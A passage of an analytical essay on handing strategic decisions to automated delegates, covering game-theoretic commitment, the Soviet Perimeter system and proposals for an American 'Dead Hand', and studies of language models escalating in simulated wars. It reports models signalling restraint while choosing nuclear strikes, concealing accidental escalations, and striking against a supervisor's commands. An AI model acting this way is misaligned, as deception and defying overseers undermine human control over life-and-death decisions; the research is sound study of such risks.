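| **July** | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| **September** | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

On the same games, GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9 percent with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the game. A harness controls what the model remembers, which tools it has and how often it runs, as *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

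Memory makes a large difference. OpenAI reported in July that similar settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7 percent even at the lowest reasoning setting. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that this is 34 points higher than Astra's score at the highest setting with the standard harness. It also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8, because the two models used different harnesses. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models, but an owner who wants to know what a delegate could do should probably look at the higher figure, since a deployed delegate would normally keep its memory between moves.

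A harness can also contain strategies that people have worked out, which can help greatly in one unfamiliar game and not at all in another. Researchers at Duke University designed such a harness for three of the public games, and the foundation then tested it on public games the researchers had not seen. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one of these games but stayed at 0 on another. Astra's memory settings, by contrast, contain no strategy for the games.

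Astra's result weakens the claim that machines need someone to state the rules. Astra wrote compact notes on what each object did, and with the Provider Adapter it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in their use of actions. Astra also worked out what strange objects did and what counted as winning from a handful of moves, which looks much like the abduction that Hunter and Bowen say machine learning cannot supply. Some of the skill may come from practice on similar puzzles. ARC Prize suspected that such practice had inflated scores on its two earlier tests, and tried to prevent this here by making the private games unlike the public ones.

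The test provides much less evidence about strategy, because its games do not seem to contain a strategic opponent. The closest example in ARC Prize's account is a maze with guards and moving patrols. In a separate trial that let it write its own software, Astra built a model of the patrols and checked its predictions against what it observed. That method works if the patrols follow a fixed rule, but it would not work for long against a raider who watches where the convoys go and changes his habits. ARC Prize describes the games' mechanics and goals as deterministic and closed-ended, and cautions that they do not represent the open-endedness of the real world, though it does not explicitly say that no game includes an adaptive opponent.

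### What carries over to war and business

The rules in all these contests stayed fixed, even when the program had to discover them, and a clear result showed whether it had succeeded. The programs could also practise and make mistakes without hurting anyone. Sokota and colleagues describe a similar limit when they write that their methods suit problems for which people can build fast, accurate simulators.

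A headquarters that ran one staff war game a day would need about 446,000 years to play as many games as Ataraxos did. A computer simulation of a war can run fast enough, but its accuracy is much harder to establish. A program can reproduce Stratego exactly by following its rules, whereas the rules of a simulated war are based on people's beliefs about morale, supply and what the enemy wants.

More practice in a simulator can make the simulator's errors more dangerous. Suppose there are 10,000 possible plans, each with a true 50 percent chance of success. The simulator doesn't account for trucks running out of fuel, so it gives five of the plans a 90 percent chance. A staff officer who tries ten plans at random has about a 0.5 percent chance of finding one of the five. An automated system that tries every plan will find all five and recommend one of them. The extensive search that makes self-play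 so effective in Go would therefore lead the system to a plan that the simulator overrates.

Some parts of war and business meet the conditions. A missile's flight follows known physics, and an auction has published rules, so a delegate can easily practise both in a simulator and compare the simulator with real results. The case for delegating is weaker when the decision is whether to start a war or enter a market, because there are few comparable examples and the opponents may change the contest in response. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) opens with the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz's view that no model of the art of war can support a commander at all times. The programs since Samuel's have shown that a player can do without a complete theory if it has a reliable place to practise.

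## Can it pay to give up control of the decision?

Handing a decision to a machine can help an owner even if the machine chooses no better than he would, because opponents may act differently once they know that he can't change his mind. Schelling called this commitment, which means giving up one's later freedom of choice in order to change what others do. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, and an enemy who knows this may decide not to attack.

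*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) takes the game of chicken from Schelling and applies it to nuclear weapons. Two drivers race towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver can commit to going straight by throwing his steering wheel out of the window, which leaves the other driver to swerve or crash. This commitment fails if the other driver doesn't see it in time or has just thrown out his own wheel.

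A player gains nothing by committing to a strategy in a two-player zero-sum game. If the convoy's owner announces that it will always sail north, the raider waits there and 8 ships arrive instead of the 9 that the mixed strategy guarantees. Commitment can help only when both sides want to avoid some outcome, such as a crash, a price war or a nuclear exchange.

### A delegate rewarded for overproducing

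In 1985 the economist John Vickers showed that a firm can earn more if it gives its manager a goal other than profit. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), Fershtman and Judd worked out which goals competing owners would choose for their managers. The manager can also be a program.

Suppose two firms sell the same product, and the price minus the unit cost is 12 minus their total output. If each makes 4 units, each unit earns 12 − 8 = 4, and each firm's profit is 16. Neither can gain by changing its output alone, since making 3 or 5 units would reduce its profit to 15.

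Now firm A's owner adds a bonus of 3 per unit to the score that its delegate maximises, and lets firm B see this. The delegate behaves as if each unit cost 3 less to make, so it produces more. B's delegate, which still maximises profit, cuts its output because extra units would push the price down too far. A ends up producing 6 units and B produces 3. Each unit now earns a profit of 3, so A's total profit rises to 18 and B's falls to 9.

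B's owner can add a bonus too. If both owners choose the best bonus given the other's choice, each pays 2.4 per unit.

| Bonus per unit (A, B) | Output (A, B) | Profit (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| **0, 0** | 4, 4 | 16, 16 |
| **3, 0** | 6, 3 | 18, 9 |
| **2.4, 2.4** | 4.8, 4.8 | 11.52, 11.52 |
| **0, 2.4** | 3.2, 5.6 | 10.24, 17.92 |

Both firms earn less than they would if bonuses were impossible, although their customers pay lower prices. Neither owner gains by going back to his real goal alone, because dropping the bonus while his rival keeps one would cut his profit from 11.52 to 10.24. Wiener's rule was that the machine's purpose should be the one its owner really desires. In this market, an owner who follows that rule earns less than a rival who doesn't. An owner still has to know his real goal, because otherwise he can't work out which distortion of it would be profitable.

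The gain depends entirely on the rival's reaction. If A's owner keeps the bonus secret and B still makes 4 units, A's delegate makes 5.5 units at a profit of 2.5 each. A's total profit is then 13.75, less than it would have earned without the bonus. Fershtman and Judd assume that managers know each other's contracts, and argue that they would learn them in time because firms seldom change them. This argument is less convincing for software, because its owner can change its instructions quickly.

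A rival can also defend itself by committing to a fixed output. If B's owner orders its delegate to make exactly 4 units whatever happens, A's bonus again leaves A with 13.75. Fershtman and Judd considered this defence and thought it impractical when demand or costs are uncertain, since owners hire managers partly to respond to conditions that the owners can't observe. A delegate that is free to respond to those conditions can also be manipulated by a rival.

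### The same instruction in a different market

When firms compete by setting prices, the best distortion is in the opposite direction. Suppose two insurers sell cover that the law requires everyone to buy. Each sells 4 units plus the amount by which the rival's price exceeds its own. If both maximise profit, each charges 4 above cost, sells 4 units and earns 16, as before. If one owner visibly deducts 3 from the delegate's score for every unit sold, that delegate raises its price to 6 above cost, and the rival responds by raising its own to 5 above cost. The first firm sells only 3 units but earns 18, and the rival sells 5 units and earns 25.

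Rivals in the first market respond to aggression by retreating, while those in the second respond to restraint with restraint. If both insurers make the best deduction, 4 per unit, each charges 8 above cost and earns 32 at the customers' expense. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, found the same contrast between quantity and price competition.

An owner who mistakes one market for the other earns less profit. The table shows a firm's profit when its rival maximises profit.

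| Visible instruction | Firms choose outputs | Firms set prices |
|---|---|---|
| **Bonus of 3 per unit** | 18 | 10 |
| **Profit only** | 16 | 16 |
| **Deduction of 3 per unit** | 10 | 18 |

The bonus beats rewarding profit alone only if the owner is more than 75 percent sure that the firms choose outputs. A less confident owner could use a smaller bonus, but at even odds any bonus or deduction does worse than none. Real firms often choose both capacity and prices, so their owners may have trouble telling which kind of market they are in. The case for a goal other than profit alone is therefore weakest when the game model is incomplete.

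Fershtman and Judd also found that the distortion fades as the number of firms grows, and that it shrinks when the firms' costs are uncertain and unrelated. There is little evidence that owners behave this way. Chopin tested a model of this kind against data on executives' pay in *Executive compensation in oligopolies* and failed to confirm its predictions. Most of the firms rewarded managers for higher profits.

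### Retaliation without a person

Nuclear threats are hard to believe because carrying them out would probably destroy the country that made them. Once enemy missiles have landed, retaliation saves nobody, and an attacker might gamble that the surviving leaders won't order it. A machine that launches automatically would remove that hope. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the strategist Herman Kahn imagined the extreme case, a doomsday machine that would destroy all human life if its computer detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the United States. He thought it would deter better than any real weapon, but rejected it because a single failure would kill everyone and nobody could stop it.

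A rough calculation shows how reliable a threat must be to meet Kahn's objection. Suppose a disputed province is worth 10 to its owner, who would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. If the person in charge would never carry out the threat, and the opponent seizes the province half the time, the average loss is 5. If a machine is certain to carry it out, war follows whenever the opponent defies the threat or the machine launches by mistake. The machine is the better choice only if the combined chance of those two events is below 0.5 percent, so making the threat more credible isn't enough unless it works almost every time.

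Such a machine may also be unnecessary. Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, recalls that von Neumann treated the nuclear standoff as a prisoner's dilemma and favoured attacking at once, because rational, self-interested opponents could not be expected to hold back. Yet both sides held back throughout the Cold War. Field concludes that deterrence rests on how people actually behave, which game theory's usual assumptions describe badly. Uncertainty about whether human leaders would retaliate may be enough to deter an attacker. Schelling made a related point with his "threat that leaves something to chance". A climber roped to another can't credibly threaten to jump, but he can frighten his companion by stepping closer to the edge, where he might slip.

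### What the Soviet Union built

The Soviet system Perimeter, often nicknamed the Dead Hand, is the closest thing to an automatic deterrent that any state is known to have built. It used missiles that could transmit launch orders directly to missile silos if an attack had destroyed the normal chain of command. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes the sequence as far as fragmentary records allow. The leadership first had to send a preliminary command, which authorised a reserve command post to order a launch only after the post had confirmed nuclear explosions and established that the leaders and the General Staff's central command post were gone.

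We don't know how much freedom the operators of that post had. West Hawaii Today (2012) reported that Valery Yarynich, a veteran of the Soviet rocket forces, had visited the deep concrete bunkers where a handful of duty officers might have to decide. According to Podvig, Soviet documents show that officials in the 1980s discussed a fully automatic mode, which they would switch on in a period of danger after warning the adversary. The idea lacked support among the leaders, and the system never operated that way. The Soviet Union therefore seems to have considered trusting a machine with this decision and decided against it.

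Perimeter is an odd kind of commitment because it was secret. Yarynich told West Hawaii Today's writer that keeping it secret was "utter stupidity", because an adversary can't be deterred by something he has never heard of. But Perimeter may also have been meant to restrain the Soviets themselves. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a Wired article in which Yarynich and another Soviet veteran said this was its purpose. Leaders who knew that retaliation was certain would feel less pressure to launch on an uncertain warning. The system could do this even in secret, though the evidence that it was meant to is two men's recollections. Guaranteed retaliation is also dangerous if the sensors are wrong, and RAND lists a false indication of attack by the Dead Hand among three main paths to an inadvertent nuclear war.

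### The proposal for an American equivalent

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving American presidents too little time to decide. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive and a submarine-launched one about 15, but a hypersonic cruise missile might allow only six. They suggested that the president choose responses in advance and that an artificial intelligence detect the attack, pick the response that fits, and order it. Unlike Perimeter, this system would have to assess what kind of attack was coming. They conceded that nuclear war offers no equivalent of the repeated practice that taught programs to play Go.

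In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) denied that warning times had shrunk so much. Hypersonic gliders are slower than ordinary ballistic missiles over long distances, and cruise missiles off the American coast were a danger during the Cold War too. His stronger argument is that a nuclear command system would lack the complete and reliable information that a Go program always has about the board. An enemy would feed the system false data before a war and destroy its sensors once fighting began. He preferred cheaper ways to ensure that somebody survives to decide, such as mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight, or sealed letters of instruction aboard submarines.

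Five years later, Lowther and McGiffin returned to the proposal in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. A new president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would only remind the president of the response chosen for the most similar attack. In a crisis, the president could switch the system to automatic mode and tell the adversary, much as Soviet officials had once discussed doing. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree before the system passed information on, and people would step in if the algorithms disagreed.

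Deciding calmly beforehand is better than deciding in ten minutes without rehearsal, and manual mode allows this without giving up control. Automatic mode has a flaw that better algorithms won't fix. If the president and the advisers never imagined the attack, the system will match it to the nearest scenario on the list and carry out a response chosen for a different attack. Agreement among several algorithms protects against their separate mistakes, but not against false data that they all receive.

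It is also hard to prove that the machine is on. An adversary who hears that the system is in automatic mode can't tell whether this is a bluff, and a president who can switch it on can presumably switch it off. Because an override lets a person change the outcome, it makes an accident less likely but also makes the threat less believable.

### Do people believe an automated threat?

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the commitment argument with three survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. They first read a vague version of the warning, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon. Either Putin would decide to launch, or an artificial intelligence would launch automatically.

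The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public, about half of whom read each explicit threat. Those who read the automated threat rated the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than the other group did, and the chance of an accidental launch over 13 points higher. Twenty percent of them strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9 percent of the other group.

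The text in the first experiment stated outright that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. A second experiment, with about 1,060 people in February 2024, left that sentence out. The automated threat was still more credible, but its effect on people's willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024, 117 Members of Parliament read all three versions.

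| | Vague threat | Explicit, Putin decides | Explicit, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Estimated chance of nuclear use** | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| **Opposition to defying the threat (7-point scale)** | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| **Estimated chance of an accident** | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation made no significant difference to the MPs' estimates of either chance, but support for defying the threat was about 9 percentage points lower when it was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates when there was no human to reason with, or expected that backing down to a machine would be easier to explain to voters.

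These results probably overstate what a real government could achieve, because respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. They also fall far short of the reliability that the calculation about the province requires. In the first experiment, 45 percent of the public still supported defying an explicit threat. Survey opinions don't forecast what a government would do, but automating a threat that fails anywhere near that often would be catastrophic. Schwartz and Horowitz say their findings do not mean that states should adopt such systems, and they worry that some leaders will be tempted to.

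### When each side fears the other's speed

Speed is a separate advantage that doesn't depend on anyone seeing the commitment. A side whose machine decides in seconds can act before an opponent who has to wait for a minister's decision. In the invented example below, A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | B keeps people in charge | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people in charge** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
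| **A delegates** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

A side that delegates alone gets 8 rather than 10 because a fast machine might start a war by mistake, so each side prefers to keep people in charge as long as the other does. But a side that keeps people in charge while the other delegates gets nothing. If A thinks there is a chance p that B has delegated, keeping people in charge is worth 10 − 10p to A and delegating is worth 8 − 4p, so A should delegate once p exceeds one third. B reasons the same way, and both can end up with 4 although neither wanted to automate. This has the same structure as Schelling's surprise attack problem. Secrecy makes the problem worse because software gives an observer few outward signs of who is in control.

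Better information about the other side would help, and so would making it less disastrous to be slow. If the side that keeps people in charge could count on a payoff of 5 instead of 0 when the other delegates, doing so would be the better choice whatever the other side did. O'Brien's mobile command posts and submarines would have this effect. Soviet planners reached a similar conclusion around 1970. According to Podvig, they considered launching on warning but chose to ride out an attack and then retaliate, which required hardened silos and reliable communications. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

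The opposite policy is to make the adversary hurry too. Lowther and McGiffin list this among the alternatives to their automated system. They say the United States could place fast missiles near its adversaries' borders, in the hope that shared danger would lead to arms control. That might happen, but in the example this policy lowers the adversary's payoff from keeping people in charge, which gives it a stronger reason to automate.

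If delegating alone were worth 12 instead of 8, no reassurance or protection of this kind would be enough, because each side would want to delegate even if it were certain that the other had not. Only an agreement that both could enforce would stop them.

### Delegates that read each other's instructions

People can use programs to make a kind of commitment they couldn't make otherwise, because others can inspect a program's text. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz used this idea to define program equilibrium. Each owner submits a program that can read the other's program before it acts, and the programs are in equilibrium if neither owner would gain by submitting a different one.

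Suppose the two countries that share a fishery fish for only one season. With ordinary strategies both overfish and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both limited their catch. Now suppose each submits this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, limit the catch; otherwise overfish." Both limit their catch and get 3. A country that submits anything else faces an opponent that overfishes, and can then get no more than 1. Committing to the program therefore lets the countries cooperate even though there is no second season in which to punish cheating.

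The owners need to know a lot for this arrangement to work. Each must be sure that the program it has been shown is the one that will run. Both must also submit exactly the same text, because even an extra comma makes the programs different, and both fleets then overfish. Later versions use programs that simulate or reason about each other instead of comparing texts, so the wording can differ. Many outcomes can still be equilibria, including lopsided ones, so the owners have to agree on which one to aim for. They also need to know which moves count as cheating. If neither program mentions private fishing boats, a country can submit the agreed text and still overfish with its private fleet.

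In 2021, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed what they call a safe Pareto improvement, a change in the delegates' instructions that leaves every owner at least as well off, however the delegates would have resolved the original game. Owners therefore don't need to predict how their delegates will play.

In a hypothetical dispute, two countries each have a delegate who either demands a strip of seabed or yields it. If one demands and the other yields, the first gets 2 and the second gets 0. If both yield, each gets 1. If both demand, their warships fight and each loses 8. The countries agree to send unarmed boats instead, so that each loses only 2 in a clash, but they order their delegates to keep choosing as if each would lose 8. The delegates then make the same choices as before, so any clash does less harm and every other outcome is unchanged.

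In the equilibrium where both delegates randomise, switching to unarmed boats helps the countries only if the delegates keep using the old cost figure, which is now false. Before the switch, each delegate demands the seabed one time in nine, and each country averages 0.89. If the owners switched and told the delegates the true cost, the delegates would demand it one time in three, and the average would fall to 0.67. If the delegates kept the old figure, the average would rise to 0.96. Here again an owner does better by giving the delegate a goal that differs slightly from his own, and the other side gains too.

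Owners who use this method don't need to know which equilibrium their delegates will reach, which is a considerable advantage in games that have several. They do need to assume that a delegate treats two games with the same structure the same way. Each owner must be able to check the other's orders, or one of them could send warships against unarmed boats. They must also list every outcome and know that its replacement is no worse for either side. Two countries can probably do that for a dispute over seabed, but for a whole war they would need a complete model, which nobody has.

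## How do language models behave when they command in simulated wars?

Researchers test automated commanders in simulated wars, as Wiener expected military planners to do, because no army can start real wars as experiments. The commander is now usually a language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. It can read a briefing and write a reply, so it can play a head of state without any training in the particular game. But it lacks the millions of practice games that made Ataraxos good at Stratego. Its choices depend on what it learned from human writing and on how its developers trained it afterwards.

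### Eight nations and a menu of actions

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, ran an early experiment with a typical design. Eight invented nations, loosely based on real ones, share a world for 14 days, and the same language model plays all eight. Each day it receives a prompt with each nation's aims and history, figures such as military strength, and a record of events so far. It writes private reasoning, then picks up to three actions from a menu of 27 that runs from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and it can also send messages. All the nations' choices are revealed at once, and a second language model summarises the consequences for the next day's prompt. The researchers told the model that its actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation.

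In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025), who later reused this design, explain how it measures escalation. Each action receives a score from −2, for moves such as opening peace talks, to 60, for a nuclear attack. A language model chooses its words partly at random and may act differently on the same briefing, so the researchers ran each simulation ten times.

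Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Most did so even when the game began in peace. The models tended to build up arms against one another, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), in 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 later models, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's commands.

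Games between machines don't show whether people would have done better, so Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave the same crisis to people and models. They asked 214 national security specialists, in 48 teams, to advise an American president during a confrontation with Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Three models then played the same game, each writing out a whole team's discussion before choosing. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models resembled the experts less.

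The president's instructions put the lives of American crews first and avoiding escalation third. Adding them to the briefing made GPT-3.5 fire on the Chinese boats more often. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change what the models did. A model that plays pacifists and sociopaths the same way would be a poor stand-in for an adversary in a staff exercise.

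Lamparth and colleagues recall that when the US military replaced human players with computer models, long before language models existed, play became more "rational" and nuclear use became more common. Comparisons between language models and people are still scarce. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) describes another, in which six models and a group of business students received the same briefings and menus of options in four simulations.

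### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate contest between three newer models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two nuclear powers inspired by the early Cold War. State Alpha had 1,944 warheads and 16 army divisions, and State Beta had 347 warheads and 140 divisions.

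On each turn, a model first assessed the situation and its opponent's honesty, then forecast the opponent's next move. It then publicly signaled what it meant to do and chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions formed a ladder of 30 steps. Eight were concessions, one returned all forces to their positions before the crisis, eleven were diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure, and ten were nuclear. Payne gave each step a value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population, but the models saw only the descriptions.

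Each model could see its opponent's signals and actions from the last five turns, and a separate record of serious deceptions faded more slowly. Nuclear actions carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that pushed the action one to three steps higher, and only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

Nine games had no deadline and could last 40 turns. The other twelve ended after 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory won. The table leaves out games that a model played against itself.

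| | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| **GPT-5.2** | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

These are small numbers. If deadlines made no difference and each model's wins fell at random among its games, splits as lopsided as Claude's and GPT-5.2's would each still come up about 6 percent of the time. The games with deadlines also had different stories, including an imminent first strike and a plot to overthrow the government, so the deadline was not the only difference.

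GPT-5.2's conduct is firmer evidence than its results. Without a deadline, its actions had an average value of 78, and it reached 450, the value of a limited nuclear strike, in 17 percent of games. With a deadline, the average was 200, and it reached 450 in every game. In one game with a deadline, it acted with restraint for most of the first 18 turns. Gemini detected that GPT-5.2 kept doing less than it signalled, and predicted that it would launch an all-out conventional attack on turn 19. GPT-5.2 instead chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into full-scale nuclear war.

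In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached a step that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. He counts every step from 450 up, which appears to include two steps, at 850 and 950, that are described as threats rather than attacks. Full-scale nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of the game about an imminent first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a lower step it had chosen.

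Threats mostly failed to make opponents de-escalate. After 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", the opponent de-escalated on the next turn 27 percent of the time. After a model crossed the 450 line, the opponent did so 18 percent of the time according to Payne's main text and 14 percent according to his appendix. These figures show that players could not rely on threats, but measuring what the threats achieved would require knowing how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened.

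Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. Payne prompted the models to consider telling the opponent about accidents, but no model explained that an escalation had been unintended. Opponents tended to treat accidents as deliberate. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return to the start line, which accounted for 6.9 percent of choices.

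### What the rules rewarded

Whether these results reveal something about the models depends partly on what the game rewarded. According to Payne's appendix, the side that took the higher step on a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two steps, and a lead of five points won outright. If the proportion held exactly, a limited nuclear strike (450) against a major conventional offensive (80) would gain territory for a gap of 370, while the same offensive against an opponent that withdrew (0) would gain territory for a gap of only 80. Nuclear fighting also destroyed forces on both sides, including up to 70 percent of conventional forces in a single turn, but these losses could affect the result only through later turns, and civilian deaths did not count toward it.

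Payne describes territory as a stand-in for any advantage that one side gains at the other's expense. The contest was therefore close to zero-sum, except for a rule that ended the game if both sides launched everything at once. The game left little room for the shared interests that Schelling saw in nearly every real conflict. A concession could help the side that made it only by calming the opponent for later turns.

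The briefings also encouraged escalation. One warned that backing down would make allies defect, and another stated that survival required "decisive nuclear action". A deadline removed another reason for restraint, because nobody can retaliate after the last turn. In a contest over mining rights, GPT-5.2 noted on the final turn that it was behind and would have no later chance to recover. It then launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

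Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's training, in which developers reward answers that human raters approve of, gave it a reluctance to escalate that only extreme pressure overcomes. The model may also have responded to the value of the last turn. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment can't separate them.

The rules don't fully explain this behavior, since all three models played under them and behaved differently. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. The scoring also doesn't explain why no model made even a symbolic concession. That step had a value of −5, so a model would have lost hardly any more territory by taking it than by returning to the start line, which the models did 45 times. The warnings in the briefings may be responsible, or the models may have learned from human writing that any concession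 ruins a reputation. Running the same games with briefings that reward compromise would help settle this.

### Calmer instructions

If a briefing can push a model towards war, a different one should be able to restrain it. Elbaum and Panter replayed Rivera and colleagues' game from its peaceful start with one small model, Mistral-7B. They tried two kinds of change that need no technical training: lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how readily the model picks less likely words, and adding fewer than 50 words to the prompt. They ran each version ten times.

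| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| **None (temperature 1)** | 6.37 | |
| **Temperature 0.5** | 3.96 | 38% |
| **Temperature 0.01** | 3.33 | 48% |
| **Add advice on how conflicts escalate** | about 5.9 | 8% |
| **Ask it to weigh its aims against the risks** | 4.61 | 28% |
| **Ask it to think about de-escalation** | 2.76 | 57% |

With the original prompt, the eight nations took about six nuclear actions over the ten runs. When the prompt asked the model to think about de-escalation before acting, they took none. Telling the model how conflicts escalate reduced nuclear actions much less.

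The scoring may exaggerate the effect of temperature. One nuclear attack counts as much as thirty peace initiatives, so removing a few rare, random choices greatly lowers the average score. Removing them is still useful, but a low temperature also makes a model stick to its most likely choice, which in another model or crisis might be to attack.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but they tested only one small model with ten runs per version, which is weak evidence for that conclusion. As they acknowledge, their game also doesn't measure whether the nations achieved their aims. This matters because in Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model and lost all four games against its rivals. The owner of a delegate wants it to avoid needless escalation without inviting attack, and a low escalation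 score is not evidence that it avoids inviting attack.

### The same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) has no opponent and no score. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by putting different real countries in the decision-maker's place and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force.

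The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 percent (ERNIE 4.5) to 23 percent (GLM-4.7) of their answers. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats. Recommendations to use nuclear weapons made up less than 2 percent of each model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made none.

The models did much worse on consistency. When a model was given the same escalation prompt five times, all five answers matched for only 43 percent of prompts, and for 24 percent the model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. An officer who asks only once would not see this variation. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, so their results don't show whether officers would be more consistent. Consistency also did not imply restraint, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation but recommended nuclear use most often.

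The models' choices varied widely with the country they advised. On average, they chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this a bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some of the variation may be appropriate. Adding sentences that warned of a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect, at most 8.3 percentage points.

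### Prompts, menus or models?

Jensen and colleagues found that models almost never use nuclear weapons, while Payne found that they use them in nearly every game. Touchent's experiment in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) helps explain the difference. Touchent asked nine models to make a single decision in the last round of a contest against a country without nuclear weapons. Launching a nuclear strike would win the contest immediately, and nobody could retaliate. Touchent presented the contest as an academic game, told each model that its leaders expected it to win, and did not mention civilians.

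GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments, so its results show how much a model's behavior can depend on the test. For Payne's games, the table uses his count of every step from 450 up.

| Test | Situation | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Jensen and colleagues** | One written scenario, no winner | Under 2% of answers |
| **Payne, no deadline** | Up to 40 turns, the opponent can retaliate | 17% of games |
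| **Payne, deadline** | 12 to 20 turns, more territory wins | 100% of games |
| **Touchent, in English** | Already winning, no retaliation possible | 100% of 30 runs |

The first two figures are closer than they look, because a long game gives a model many chances to use a nuclear weapon. A model with a 1 percent chance of using one each turn would do so in about 18 percent of 20-turn games. Game length can't explain the results in the games with deadlines, which lasted 11 turns on average, because even a 2 percent chance per turn would lead to nuclear use in only about 20 percent of games that long. What a test rewards therefore seems to explain most of the difference between Payne's results and those of Jensen and colleagues.

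Behavior also depends on the model. In Touchent's game, GPT-5.2 launched in every English run, whether it was losing, level or ahead. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 percent of runs when it would otherwise lose, and in none when it was level or ahead.

Wording unrelated to strategy can have an equally large effect. When it was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. Adding an instruction to reason entirely in English raised the English-prompt rate to 93 percent, while adding one to reason in Japanese gave 37 percent. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about the bomb dwells more on its victims, and the model did mention moral costs more often in Japanese. But models that launched almost every time in English also did so in Japanese, so the language seems to change the decision only when it is already close.

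Limiting models to a fixed list of options probably affects their answers least in a crisis. When Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of prompts with a "none of the above" option, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation, and most of the alternatives they proposed combined the listed options or attached conditions to them. A fixed list can still distort the results if it leaves out the options in between. On arms control, where the original choices were only to cooperate or refuse, the models rejected both in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time.

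### What a calm result proves

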